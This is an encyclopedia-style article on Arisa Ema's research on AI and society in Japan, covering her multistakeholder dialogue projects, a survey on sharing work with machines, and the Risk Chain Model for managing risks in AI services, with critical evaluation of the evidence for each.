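# Arisa Ema's research on AI governance and AI and society in Japan

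## Ema's approach to AI and society

Arisa Ema is a researcher at the University of Tokyo who studies how people decide where to use artificial intelligence (AI) and on what terms. Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Most of her projects rely on multistakeholder dialogue, an organised discussion in which different kinds of stakeholder work on the same question. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, provides, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system. Ema also helped develop the Risk Chain Model, a method for tracing risks through an AI service, and has served on AI policy bodies in Japan and at the United Nations.

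Ema studied surveillance before she turned to AI. According to her curriculum vitae, her 2012 doctorate at the University of Tokyo dealt with public attitudes to surveillance technologies and the conflict between security and privacy. She then spent three years at Kyoto University and returned to Tokyo in 2015. In 2019 she joined the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), the university institute whose AI Governance Project later published the Risk Chain Model. Since November 2023 she has been an associate professor at Tokyo College, another institute at the university.

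### AI as a social choice

STS researchers generally reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Ema bases her teaching on that rejection. In the description of her graduate course in *AI and Society Dialogue*, she asks students what kind of society they are aiming for, and what technology and people can each do to bring it about. She sets aside two familiar questions, how to get society to accept a technology and how technology can change society, which both take the technology as given.

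In her lecture slides *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* ("AI and our society"), Ema (2025) explains that machine learning relies on statistics and so assumes that the future will be like the past. A system that learns from a society's records will therefore reproduce the discrimination in them. One of her examples is a recruitment system that marked down applications containing words relating to women, and which its developers gave up.

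Better data or a better algorithm can sometimes fix this kind of bias, but someone still has to decide which patterns from the past are defects and which are useful information, and they cannot decide that on accuracy alone. Ema treats AI as a matter of social choice in this sense, and she has spent much of her career on the question of who makes the choice.

### The AIR study group

A journal cover prompted Ema's first AI project. In *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* (2018), a talk for the Carnegie Council, she recalls that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) gave its journal a new title and cover in 2014. The cover showed a cartoon-style girl cleaning a room. JSAI said the figure was a vacuum cleaner in human form. Critics thought the researchers had not considered gender at all, and the BBC reported the controversy. JSAI later set up an ethics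 committee, which issued guidelines for the society's members in 2017.

Ema and her colleagues responded by starting a study group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR). The World Economic Forum's profile *Arisa Ema* lists her as a co-founder. The group's members included AI and robotics researchers, philosophers, an anthropologist, and specialists in sociology and law. From November 2016 to March 2020, the group ran a project with public research funding. Ema writes in the project's final report, *多様な価値への気づきを支援するシステムとその研究体制の構築* (on a system for noticing diverse values), that people with different values now live apart, and that when they meet over a new technology, the result is often an unexpected public fight. The group wanted a safe place to argue about a technology before anyone put it into use.

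In practice, this meant holding many meetings. In 2017, 44 people took part in a nine-session workshop series on draft ethical design guidance from the engineers' association IEEE, and about 70 attended a public dialogue event that September at Tokyo's Miraikan science museum. AIR also wrote a report of about 130 pages on AI and work for the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament, and briefed legislators on it. In another exercise, reported in *人工知能と社会について考える場づくりの実践* (on creating places to discuss AI and society), Ema, Nagakura and colleagues asked experts to describe a dystopia, reasoning that people's fears reveal the society they want.

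*Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power*, which Ema published with ten colleagues in 2019, examines a dispute between engineers and humanities scholars. It arose after researchers used fan fiction from the internet as data for a system to extract and filter sexual expressions. The researchers and the writers understood "public" differently. Anyone could read the stories online, but the writers did not always know that others might use them so openly, and had not always agreed to it. They were also a vulnerable community in a weak legal position.

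### Three books

In *AI shakai no arukikata* ("A traveler's guide to the AI society"), a book for general readers, Ema (2019) declines to give AI a single definition and does not see the lack of one as a failure. The book is based on the idea that the term brings together people who would otherwise have little to discuss, because engineers, officials, companies and philosophers can all talk about AI in their own words. Ema advises readers to avoid long arguments over definitions and to work out what each group expects from AI and what worries it.

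The chapters do this one community at a time, starting with engineers and their technical problems, then moving to science policy, business and working life, and finally philosophy, ethics and law. Between chapters, a short story follows a group of travellers from one community to the next. Ema gives the most importance to the boundary-spanner, her term for a person who connects groups that use the same word in different ways. Leaving AI undefined works well for starting a conversation, but a regulator or a company's risk manager must eventually say which systems a rule covers.

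*Illustrations and diagrams AI To Shakai* (2021) considers the futures that communities might choose. According to Ema's description on the University of Tokyo's page for the book, the opening chapter pairs attractive visions of society with their less attractive sides. A society that uses AI to save energy also manages people's behaviour, because it saves energy by guiding what they do. A society in which everyone can find a community that shares their interests may also become homogeneous, because people no longer come across other values. Ema presents the two sides of each pair as parts of the same future, so readers cannot choose the benefit without the drawback.

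The pairs are useful for getting people to talk, but how tightly each pair is linked is an empirical question. Better insulation saves energy without steering anyone's behavior, and a designer can sometimes weaken a trade-off that looks fixed. Ema allows for this. She wants a response that combines technology, design, public attitudes and institutions, and she ends the book with what companies, developers and consumers can do.

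In her book *Bunshin robot to no Tsukiaikata* ("How to 'get along with' avatar robots?"), Ema (2024) draws on her research with the "pilots" of OriHime, a remotely operated robot made by Ory Laboratory. The pilots have physical disabilities that make it hard to leave home or hospital, and some of them use the robots to serve customers in a café. One bedridden pilot told Ema of the joy of walking and working by remote control. Ema writes that the remark changed her understanding of the problem. She came to see isolation from society, more than the physical limit itself, as what weighs most on people who cannot move. She also describes encounters in which a customer pities the pilot at first but the two come to relate as equals, which she attributes to talking without judging by appearance.

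She also warns that if people can work from anywhere, employers may come to expect them to work all the time, and she does not want the robots used for that. The pilots' accounts are good evidence of what the technology makes possible for some people. But they come only from people who took up the work, so they cannot show how many others with similar disabilities would want it or keep doing it.

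### Dividing a job into tasks

The 2019 and 2021 books both contain a column on Ema's task separation workshop, an exercise in dividing a job into tasks and asking which to give to machines. The essay *Tasks and Values* (Ema, 2018) compares two Japanese hotels and explains the reasoning that such an exercise depends on.

Ema starts from the claim that machines replace tasks more readily than whole jobs, so debates about automation should focus on tasks. One example is cleaning at the Hen-na Hotel in Nagasaki Prefecture, which uses robots for reception, concierge and other services. The manager told AIR's researchers that the hotel had meant to hand cleaning over to robots, but it ended up using robots for the corridors and people for the guest rooms. Corridors need constant cleaning and nobody inspects them closely, while a single hair in a guest room can bring a complaint.

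The next step is to ask what the organisation is trying to offer, since the same task may suit a machine in one organisation and a person in another. Kagaya, a luxury hotel in Ishikawa Prefecture, also installed machines, but out of the guests' sight. Its staff used to do the heavy work of carrying elaborate meals to the rooms. An automatic system now transports the food, which gives them more time for guests. The machines at Kagaya support the human staff, whereas at the Hen-na Hotel robots are the main staff and humans support them. On Ema's account, a manager who copies a competitor's robots without asking what the hotel is trying to offer will probably get the wrong ones.

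Ema next considers the work that machines create. Somebody has to maintain the robots and give them instructions, so "cleaning" may come to mean cleaning the robot. Finally, she asks whether workers can refuse technology that feels invasive or controlling. She expects suffering at work to grow until each worker can do so, and she wants researchers to put this unease into words, since a manager might dismiss it as selfishness.

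The refusal step is the weakest part in practice. An employer can run the whole exercise without giving anyone a veto. Neither the essay nor the Carnegie Council talk quotes a hotel worker, and the Hen-na account comes from the manager. Dividing up the tasks also doesn't resolve the fear about jobs, which Ema calls misplaced in the essay. She writes there that robots cut the hotel's staff to about a third of what it would otherwise need, but in the talk she says the hotel reduced its employees by a third. The figures are very different, but both mean the hotel needs fewer people, as she acknowledged to her audience. The exercise helps people decide how to share out work, but not who bears the loss when there is less of it.

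### What different groups wanted from machines

Before the dialogue projects were well under way, Ema and the AIR group used a survey to try to measure how much stakeholders' views differed. Ema's *人と機械の関係性* (on relations between people and machines) reports the survey's two rounds, from December 2015 and February 2016. Earlier surveys had tended to ask when machines would equal humans. Ema considered that question determinist and instead asked how people and machines would share work over the next ten years. The questionnaire used the phrase "intelligent machines and systems" instead of "AI", with examples such as self-driving cars and automated health checks.

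For the first round, the researchers recruited through academic mailing lists, the mailing list of a science fiction writers' club, Facebook groups and leaflets. They kept 801 of 822 replies, and a survey company supplied 500 members of the public. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) explain in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* that they included fiction writers, an unusual choice, because many AI researchers say science fiction influenced their work. In the second round, the researchers recruited another 500 people through the survey company: AI researchers in private firms, lawyers, government and think-tank staff, media workers and people in religious occupations.

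| First-round group | Number | Men | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| Humanities and social science researchers | 112 | 77% | 82% |
| Policy and research funding | 79 | 86% | 82% |
| Science fiction and other creative work | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| Other science, engineering and medical researchers | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| General public | 500 | 50% | 6% |

Respondents considered eight areas: driving, childcare, elder care, life choices such as marriage and jobs, health management, creative work, disaster prevention and military activity. For each, they chose humans alone, humans using machines, machines under human supervision or machines almost entirely, or said they did not know. The differences between groups were statistically significant in every area and largest for driving, which about one in ten of the public would leave almost entirely to machines,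 compared with about four in ten of the AI researchers and of the creative group. Across the groups, people were more willing to hand over driving, disaster prevention and military activity than life choices or creative work. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, interpret this as a distinction between matters that need social consensus and matters of personal decision.

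People who chose machines often said that machines make fewer mistakes or are more reliable, and some of those who chose humans alone said the same of humans. Better evidence might narrow this disagreement, since it is about facts. For life choices and creative work, the usual reason was that humans ought to do these things, which evidence about reliability does not address.

The survey cannot show that profession caused the differences. As the table shows, the AI researchers were mostly men with graduate degrees and the public sample was not, so gender and education could explain part of the gap. The mailing-list respondents were also those who cared enough to reply, and the creative group had only 45 members. Ema suggests that the groups in the middle could act as a bridge between AI researchers and the public, but their intermediate average answers do not show that they can mediate. The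 ten-year horizon has now passed, and the figures record what people expected before chatbots became common.

The survey results bear on a common claim about Japan. In a 2020 interview with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, Ema said that Japanese comics and animation treat robots as part of society, and that Japan's older AI researchers care more than newer ones about philosophical questions of human intelligence. Both points are plausible, but she offered no comparative data for them, and a survey of Japan alone cannot show that Japan differs from other countries. The survey does show that the public is far more wary than the country's AI researchers and storytellers, so Japan's robot stories are weak evidence of a national attitude.

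### Who takes part, and what changes

An approach built on discussion depends heavily on who takes part. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funded the AIR project, evaluated it after the funding ended. JST's *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2020) praised the network that Ema had built among academic societies, start-ups and government, but found that the participants came mainly from the side promoting AI. People who were indifferent to the technology, or against it, had little involvement. That is a serious gap for a project about diverse values. The OriHime research partly fills it, since the pilots are neither engineers nor officials, though they too have found a use for the machines.

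It is harder to establish whether the discussions changed any decisions. The JST reviewers thought the project might be why Japan's AI researchers began to think actively about the social effects of their work. However, JSAI's ethics committee followed a public outcry, and the project's influence is hard to separate from that of the outcry. The team had planned to measure whether taking part made people more aware of other values, but Ema reports that they did not manage to do so. She relies instead on favourable questionnaires and comments from participants. She also says the team had not tested whether anyone could build the same arrangement elsewhere. The JST reviewers were similarly concerned that the exchanges depended largely on Ema personally.

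The reviewers were even less enthusiastic about the group's software for displaying several discussions side by side, so that each table could see the others' arguments. Users liked the automatic transcripts, but the reviewers did not think the team had shown that the system helped people notice different values.

In the 2019 book, Ema asks whether someone so involved can stay critical. The afterword suggests an alternative title describing the book as a record of infiltrating the AI community from 2014 to 2018. She had studied that community while working inside its academic societies, industry associations and policy bodies. Ema answers that every researcher works within certain values and assumptions, and that STS practitioners are expected to examine their own position and interests. She spends part of the last chapter describing hers as objectively as she can.

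This answer is fair but incomplete. Readers who know where she stands can take her position into account, and no outsider would have seen as much. But disclosing an interest does not remove it, and self-examination in a book does not replace outside scrutiny of a project. The JST reviewers complained that AIR had set no goal for critically assessing its own activities. Her comments on bodies she belonged to are better evidence of her independence. She was one of the members who drafted Japan's national AI principles, and in the APF Canada interview she pointed out that women made up only 13.8 per cent of that group, compared with 43.1 per cent of the European Union's equivalent.

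## How the Risk Chain Model works

The Risk Chain Model focuses multistakeholder dialogue on what could go wrong with one AI service and who should address it. Ema developed it with Takashi Matsumoto, who worked at the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and was a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo. In *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020), Matsumoto and Ema explained the model and tried it on an imaginary hiring service. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide* (2021) divides the work into five steps.

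### The problem with checklists

By 2020 governments and professional bodies had published many sets of AI principles, and some had turned them into self-assessment forms. The European Commission's pilot form had 129 items. Matsumoto and Ema thought that such documents gave a good overview of the issues but were poor working tools, because the important risks differ from one service to the next. Fairness matters a great deal in software that screens job or loan applications, but in software that inspects infrastructure from photographs, coping with noisy images and changing conditions matters more. A company that works through every item on a long list may lose sight of the few that matter most, and may spend so much on this that the AI no longer pays for itself.

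Checking only the AI model also misses many risks. Unfair results can come from the data, the algorithm or the person who acts on the output. A model that performed well in development can get worse when conditions change or users give it bad information, and the developer may have no control over either.

Matsumoto and Ema also argue that Japanese companies need a common framework for discussing AI risks. A company like Google or Facebook can collect the data, build the model and run the service itself, so it can deal with each risk wherever that works best. In Japan, they write, the data provider, model developer, computing environment operator and service provider are often different firms, so the service provider can't examine all the risks by itself. The paper contains no figures on how common this arrangement is, and companies in other countries also buy in data and models, but the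 argument applies wherever several firms share the work.

These firms may also use the same words differently. In the Japanese government's guidelines, "transparency" includes traceability and explainability. The European guidelines add communication, while Singapore's framework treats transparency and explainability as separate. Matsumoto and Ema therefore split broad terms according to who has to act. They divide explainability into "interpretability", meaning that the model can output the grounds for its result, and "understandability", meaning that the service provider presents those grounds in a form the user can follow.

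### Precedents in security and accounting

The model's central idea is that several imperfect safeguards together can give protection that no single one can. Matsumoto and Ema take this partly from layered defence in cybersecurity. They cite the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The US National Security Agency's version of layered defence calls for countermeasures in people, technology and operations.

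Their other precedent is J-SOX, Japan's rules on internal control over financial reporting. To prevent employees from recording fictitious sales, a company might check the customer's credit when the order comes in, confirm at delivery that the sale is real, check the customer's acceptance of the goods when it sends the bill, and compare the outstanding balance when it collects the money. A false sale might get past any one of these checks, but it is much less likely to get past all four.

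The comparison with accounting has a weakness, because the later safeguards in an AI service often depend on the earlier ones. Layers of defence work best when they fail independently, and the accounting checks come close to this because some of the evidence comes from the customer. In an AI service, a recruiter can't allow for a bias that nobody has measured. A long chain of controls may therefore offer less protection than expected from its length.

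### Three layers and 38 factors

Matsumoto and Ema went through ten published guidelines and sorted the issues in them into three layers. The layers contain 38 risk factors, each an element of the service that can contribute to a failure.

| Layer | Parts of the layer | Number of factors | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Model, data, application, system environment | 13 | Accuracy, data balance, traceability |
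| AI service provider | Code of conduct, operation, communication | 15 | Fairness, auditability, consensus |
| User | Understanding, action, user environment | 10 | Expectation, proper use, controllability |

"Generalization" concerns whether the AI model's judgement is skewed towards particular cases. "Consensus" is an agreement between provider and user on matters such as who is responsible for the final decision. "Expectation" means that users know how accurate the service is and where it tends to go wrong. "Controllability" means that they can correct or override it.

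The third layer covers only the direct users of a service, which in hiring means the recruiter. No layer covers the applicant, who has the most to lose from a wrong result.

### The five steps

The guide and the 2020 paper use the same imaginary service. Company A, a global group, wants help with the first screening of job applications. Its AI development department trains a model on past application forms and their pass or fail results. A recruiter loads a new form, and the software returns a pass or a fail and highlights the keywords that influenced it. The recruiter refers to this when making a decision, the head of the department approves the decision, and the company informs the applicant. The results go back into the training data, and the model updates daily.

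Step 1 is to define the service's values and objectives, which include social responsibilities as well as business aims. Company A wants to maintain or raise the standard of its hires, cut recruitment costs, serve its group companies and recruit fairly. Aims like these can conflict, and the Institute for Future Initiatives asks companies to decide at this point which should come first.

In step 2, the company and its stakeholders look for risk scenarios, or ways the service could fail to achieve those aims, and decide which are most important. The guide lists 16 for Company A. In one, recruiters rely too heavily on the AI. In another, an insider repeatedly runs forms through the system to learn which phrases produce a pass, then leaks them.

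The guide starts from the service's own aims, whereas the 2020 paper took five of its seven scenarios from principles in Japanese government guidelines, and people assessing the case added the other two. Starting from the service's aims fits better with the complaint about checklists, but a harm that doesn't interfere with any of the company's aims may never be listed. Unfair hiring, for example, could be missed unless the company included an aim like "recruit fairly" in step 1.

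Step 3 is to draw a risk chain for each important scenario. The participants pick out the relevant factors in each layer and connect them in the order the risk would emerge. Company A's case has chains for 11 of the 16 scenarios. Others, such as a leak of personal data, get only a list of controls. A chain can start in any layer and need not be a single line. For example, when the risk is that recruiters enter inaccurate results, the chain begins with the recruiters, who must understand that wrong labels will damage the model. It then passes through checks on the data and ends with the provider correcting the data and retraining the model.

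In step 4, the participants choose risk controls for the factors along the chain. These are measures that prevent, detect or respond to the risk. The participants weigh the size of the risk against the cost, so that the response doesn't become excessive or unrealistic.

Step 5 collects the controls from all the chains and sorts them by who must carry them out. At Company A, top management approves the controls and sets the fairness policy, the IT department keeps the logs, the legal department runs a reporting desk, and individual recruiters make the final decision. This step may be the most practical part of the method, because it gives each department one list of duties instead of a share in 16 separate problems. The applicant appears on the chart as a "data provider" with no role, and none of the controls gives a rejected applicant a way to question the result.

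The institute advises companies to work through the steps during a trial or development, so that the controls are in place before launch, and to review them as business conditions and the law change.

### The hiring example

Unfairness is the first of the seven scenarios in Matsumoto and Ema's 2020 paper, where it is numbered R001. In this scenario, the AI makes wrong predictions for a particular country, region, race, gender or age. The guide numbers its scenarios differently, with fairness as R013 and another scenario as R001.

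Such errors can arise when a model learns from biased records, as Ema's lectures describe. *A Risk-based Approach to AI Services* (2022), the Institute for Future Initiatives' report on a July 2021 online event, gives the example of a company that has not actively recruited women in the past.

Matsumoto and Ema identify 11 factors behind the scenario and divide them into three stages. Prevention means keeping bias out of the model, detection means noticing it, and response means what the recruiter does once the bias is known. This table lists the factors in the order the chain follows.

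| Stage | Layer | Factor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | AI system | Data balance | Adjust the training data, for example the ratio of men to women |
| Prevention | AI system | Generalization | Remove features such as gender and nationality from the model's inputs |
| Detection | AI system | Interpretability | Make the model output the grounds for its results |
| Detection | AI system | Traceability | Keep comparisons of results by group from training, and the grounds for results in use |
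| Detection | Service provider | Fairness | List the fairness concerns and tell everyone involved |
| Detection | Service provider | Transparency | Tell recruiters if the AI tends to judge certain groups negatively |
| Detection | Service provider | Consensus | Agree with recruiters on accuracy, precautions and responsibility for the final decision |
| Response | User | Human autonomy | Decide without relying too heavily on the AI |
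| Response | User | Expectation (listed as "effectiveness" among the controls) | Check the AI's accuracy and the points to watch |
| Response | User | Controllability | Settle who has the final say and whether they adopt the AI's result |
| Response | User | Proper use | Check for discrimination against any group, then make the final decision |

The prevention controls are unlikely to be enough, because a model without a gender field can still infer gender from other information, such as words relating to women. This makes it especially important to compare results by group, which requires Company A to record applicants' gender but withhold it from the model. Without this comparison, the provider may not find any bias to disclose, and the recruiter won't know that there is anything to correct.

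The recruiter's task at the end of the chain is also harder than it looks. If the provider has warned that the AI tends to mark women down, and the AI fails a woman's application, the recruiter still can't tell whether that particular result is wrong. This is because discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many applications, while the recruiter judges them one at a time. At the 2021 event, the data analyst Yosuke Motohashi suggested either correcting individual applicants' scores or looking at the whole pool and adjusting the final balance. He also pointed out that a company must define fairness clearly before it can build it into the AI. Matsumoto and Ema leave that definition to the company.

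Their chain runs in one direction, from the data to the recruiter, but the recruiter's decisions also go back into the training data, so a biased decision can later affect the model. The method allows chains that run in more than one direction, and one would have suited this service.

The example also does little to test the argument about Japanese industry. The developer, provider and users belong to the same corporate group, and top management can tell each department what to do. Separate companies would have to negotiate, and some might refuse to disclose how their models work.

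### The limits of a 70% target

Company A judges its AI by precision, the share of applicants passing its screen who go on to receive a job offer. Its target is 70%. Precision does not account for good applicants whom the AI rejected.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply, the AI passes 100 of them, and 70 receive offers. Suppose 70 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have earned offers if interviewed. The AI has met its target, but the company has lost half of its 140 suitable applicants. If most of the 70 it lost were women, the AI would also have produced the unfairness that Matsumoto and Ema rank first.

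The usual measure of this problem is recall, the share of all suitable applicants that the screen passes. In the invented case it is 70 out of 140, or 50%. Matsumoto and Ema mention recall but describe the negative predictive value, which is the share of applicants rejected by the AI who also end up without an offer. Even if Company A interviewed all 900 rejected applicants and found the 70 good ones, it would score 92% on this measure, which sounds reassuring.

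The Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (2021), the Japanese original of the guide, makes clear why Company A uses neither measure. Recruiters seldom pass applicants the AI has rejected, so the company has too little data on how those applicants would have done. It could collect some by interviewing a random sample of them, but the example includes no such control.

A job offer is also an imperfect measure of a good hire. If interviewers share the AI's bias, their offers will confirm its choices. Shizuka Shimizu, a human resources specialist at the 2021 event, said that even a very good candidate counts as a failed hire if they leave within a few months. The Institute for Future Initiatives reports that Shimizu wanted feedback from placement, evaluation and staff development as well as from hiring.

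Company A also uses 70% as a testing threshold, which is separate from the target. If fewer than 70% of a new version's answers are correct in testing, it does not go live automatically. This safeguard is weak when most applicants are rejected. If nine in ten past applicants were rejected, a model that rejected everybody would pass with 90% of its answers correct.

### What the method leaves to judgement

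A risk chain is a diagram of an argument, with no numbers on its lines. Matsumoto and Ema ask companies to rank scenarios by likelihood and severity, but their paper doesn't cover methods for finding and assessing scenarios. They rank their own seven hiring scenarios without giving estimates. By contrast, an engineer using a fault tree can assign a probability to each component's failure and calculate how likely the whole system is to fail.

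Good estimates might be hard to get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and still listed open questions about quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI. A company may be better off with an honest discussion than with invented probabilities, but without some estimate it can't tell how much a control has reduced the risk or whether the remaining risk is small enough.

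Choosing the links in the chain also takes judgement, as the hiring case shows. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022) works through Company A's case in full. Its fairness chain has eight factors instead of the 11 in the 2020 paper, with interpretability, traceability and human autonomy removed. The generalization control is also milder, because developers review the importance of the model's features instead of removing gender and nationality. Either chain may be reasonable. Ito and Ito (2024) write in *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* that there is no single correct way to respond to a risk scenario. But the shorter chain leaves out the comparison of results by group, and nothing in the method would alert a company to the omission.

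Matsumoto and Ema write that society as a whole needs to discuss which risks to accept and to what extent, especially in fields such as medicine and transport. They also say that high-risk services may need third-party evaluation. Until others settle these questions, the company running the service has to choose its own threshold for acceptable risk.

Matsumoto and Ema do not expect companies to control every factor in a chain. Data on a particular community may be hard to obtain, the model may be too complex, or users may lack the skill to judge its results. Some controls would then fail, cost too much or be impossible. Matsumoto and Ema recommend starting with the controls that reduce the risk most and are affordable and easy to manage, and they accept that two companies with the same chain may choose different ones. This is sensible advice for a company with a limited budget. But the company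 pays for the controls, while a rejected applicant bears much of the harm from leaving one out, so the two may disagree about which controls are worth having.

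## How the Risk Chain Model has been used and tested

Most published work with the Risk Chain Model comes from the AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group, which the Institute for Future Initiatives runs as joint research with Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services. The electronics company NEC and an industry body, the AI Business Promotion Consortium, provide cases and other support.

Between July 2021 and April 2022 the group published 11 cases, on subjects including a driverless bus, a cancer diagnosis system and an unstaffed convenience store. All are fictional, and the institute warns readers not to take them as criticism or approval of any real service. The engineering firm Chiyoda Corporation helped with a case about running an industrial plant but did not assess the case.

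In *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services*, Matsumoto and Ema (2021) discussed 30 uses of AI with experts and classified the aims and risk scenarios that came up. Later users can draw on these examples, but the study doesn't test the model, because nobody compared the experts' scenarios with what went wrong in real services.

A master's project from another university explains why Matsumoto and Ema switched to starting from a service's aims. In *データを活用したビジネスにおけるリスクマネジメント手法の考察* (on managing risk in data businesses), 諸角有紗 (2021) of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) writes that results from the 2020 version varied greatly depending on who did the analysis, and that it was hard to decide which risks to deal with first.

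The JAIST project adapted the model to data services and applied it to published plans for two cities. The first plan, for volunteer taxis and hospital visits, produced 16 scenarios. Although the analysis started from aims, the student expected another analyst to find different scenarios. For the second city, the student divided the services more finely, got 45 scenarios and ranked the risk factors by how many lines ran through them, but admits that a factor with many lines is not necessarily important. Only one person did the analysis, so the project could not measure how much analysts differ.

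### A case about reoffending

In *Case06 再犯可能性の検証AI*, the Institute for Future Initiatives imagines an AI that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend after release, on a ten-point scale. The defendant answers questions about matters such as work, education, drug use and family criminal history. The AI combines the answers with the defendant's criminal record, then shows the score, the answers that influenced it and similar past cases. Courts use the score as one consideration in sentencing, and police and probation officers can also see it.

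The five steps are the same as in the hiring example, but much of the content changes.

| | Hiring | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Better hires, lower costs, service to group companies, fair recruitment | Fewer repeat offences, proper use by each group of users, less work for officials, social responsibility |
| Service provider | Company A's human resources department | The Supreme Court's administrative section |
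| Users | Recruiters | Prosecutors, lay judges, police and probation officers |
| Scenarios specific to the case | The AI can't judge applicants for new kinds of job | Scores change each time the model is retrained; the AI scores everyone too harshly |
| Controls specific to the case | Separate models for different jobs | Show changes since the last score; adjust the threshold; give outside auditors access |

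The reoffending case also improves on the one-way fairness chain in Matsumoto and Ema's 2020 paper, because officials who suspect unfairness report it to the court's administrative section, which works with the developer and can have the model changed. Another control, the developer's check that the model does not depend too heavily on a single feature, is weak because a model could still disadvantage a group through education, employment and family history together, without depending heavily on any one of them.

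The accuracy target also matters more here than in hiring. The institute sets it at 75%, meaning that a quarter of the people the AI rates as dangerous do not go on to reoffend. Some of them might receive longer sentences because of the score, whereas the equivalent mistake in hiring wastes one of the company's interviews.

The institute describes overly harsh scores mainly as a burden on the officials who use them and doesn't mention the harm to defendants. Like the job applicant in the hiring case, the defendant appears on the chart of roles without any duties or rights. None of the controls lets a defendant challenge the score.

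### NEC's training programme

NEC became interested in the model through working on cases with the institute. Its staff noticed that much of the knowledge about running AI services was in individual employees' heads, and that people in different positions disagreed about which risks were important. After a well-received workshop in September 2021, NEC tried the model in its one-year AI training course.

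The Institute for Future Initiatives describes the trial in its webinar report *NECアカデミー for AI での人材育成プログラム* (2022). Four students took part in two pairs from April to July 2022. Two bank employees considered an imaginary AI for screening mortgage applications. The other pair, from the air-conditioner maker Daikin, considered one for predicting equipment failures and planning repairs. After an introductory workshop, the students worked on their cases between meetings and discussed them with Ema, Matsumoto and the other pair.

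In one of the Daikin pair's scenarios, a local rise in temperature skews the AI's judgement, so too many repair staff go to one area. Their controls included comparing the situation with past abnormal cases and preparing a procedure for the maintenance team to follow when the AI fails. The bank pair put unfairness and unexplained decisions into a single chain, with controls that included internal audits and discussions with the financial regulator.

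NEC assessed the programme by interviewing the students and their mentors. Ito and Ito conclude that it helped the students notice risks and responses they might have missed on their own, and that it encouraged consensus by showing why people need to share responsibilities.

Some of the students' comments support the first conclusion. One Daikin student said that both members of the pair thought like users, but that the service and maintenance departments saw different things, so each could fill gaps in the other's knowledge. A student from a bank's lending business learned that data scientists cannot control the risks alone, and wanted branch managers, system administrators and internal auditors involved. The mentor, an NEC project manager, thought the method could help managers find risks outside their own experience.

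The comments are weaker evidence about consensus, because the students assigned duties in imaginary services and none of them had to persuade a real department or supplier to accept a duty. There were also only four students, their skills were not tested before and after, and there was no comparison group.

The webinar panel also raised practical problems. A specialist in digital skills said that companies need to state the benefits of an AI service as well as its risks. Matsumoto agreed that companies should specify who would benefit, over how many years and on what budget. One of the NEC organisers asked how far a company can realistically take the analysis.

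### Residents and AI cameras

In *Risk Framework for the Use of AI Services Driven by Citizens Themselves*, Matsumoto, Kimura and colleagues (2023) studied a living lab in Kashiwa-no-ha, a district of Kashiwa City in Chiba Prefecture. In a living lab, residents help develop and try out services for their area. From May to September 2022, 13 people who lived, worked or studied in the district formed three groups, and each designed a service using AI cameras.

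The participants first spent three days preparing, which included practice with the model. AI and smart-city researchers and local area managers then joined the groups to look for risks. When considering controls, participants played the AI system, the service provider and the user. They had 47 cards with possible controls from earlier cases, and could add their own.

| Service | Scenarios | Risks from citizens' knowledge | Risks from experts' knowledge | Control added by citizens |
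|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended dog-walking routes | 5 | Dangerous routes, especially where there are many children | Routes that become outdated as streets change | Register each pet's breed and allergies |
| A map showing how lively local events are | 9 | Crowds that disturb neighbours, pressure to attend, exposure of private life | Altered images that make an event look dull | Limit the number of people at each place |
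| Signs showing the district's good and bad points | 6 | Anger when problems go unsolved, important problems missed | None reported | Use neutral wording |

The division between citizens and experts is approximate, and Matsumoto and colleagues also credit citizens with the point about outdated routes. But the two groups brought different knowledge. A data scientist raised the risk of altered images, while residents were better placed to foresee pressure to attend local events. The added controls are the clearest evidence of what citizens contributed, because the researchers had not put those controls on the cards.

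Matsumoto and colleagues sorted the scenarios into six categories, including fairness, safety and privacy, and judged that the groups had covered the risks comprehensively. That judgment seems too generous, because none of the groups listed a scenario about transparency, although some of their controls dealt with it. The dog-walking group also didn't list a privacy scenario, even though its service used street cameras to measure people's movement.

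The living lab involves people affected by a service in the analysis, unlike the hiring and reoffending cases. But the participants all volunteered, and Matsumoto and colleagues note that volunteers tend to be unusually well informed and motivated. The researchers call for ways to hear from the silent majority, and warn that the controls would need enough staff and money to work in practice.

### How well the model works

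There is some evidence that the model helps people list risks. In both the NEC trial and the living lab, people with different backgrounds pointed out risks that others had missed. But the benefit may come from bringing these people together rather than from the model, and a good facilitator might have done as well without it.

The claim that the model helps people agree on responsibilities has less support. Participants learned that several groups would have to act, and they produced plans showing who should do what. Nobody has shown that separate organisations accepted those duties and carried them out. The reoffending case assigns work to the Supreme Court, the police and a software company, none of which was consulted.

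None of these studies shows that the model reduces harm. The published cases are fictional, the NEC students analysed imaginary services, and the living lab produced prototypes. To test whether the model reduces harm, researchers would have to follow real services and see whether the controls prevented failures or made them less serious.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the model. Matsumoto belonged to the Deloitte group that co-ran the study group and was the first author of the living-lab study. He and Ema took part in the NEC trial, and NEC planned to use the results in its own training programmes. The JAIST project is more independent, but the student tested an adapted version and did not compare its results with a working service.

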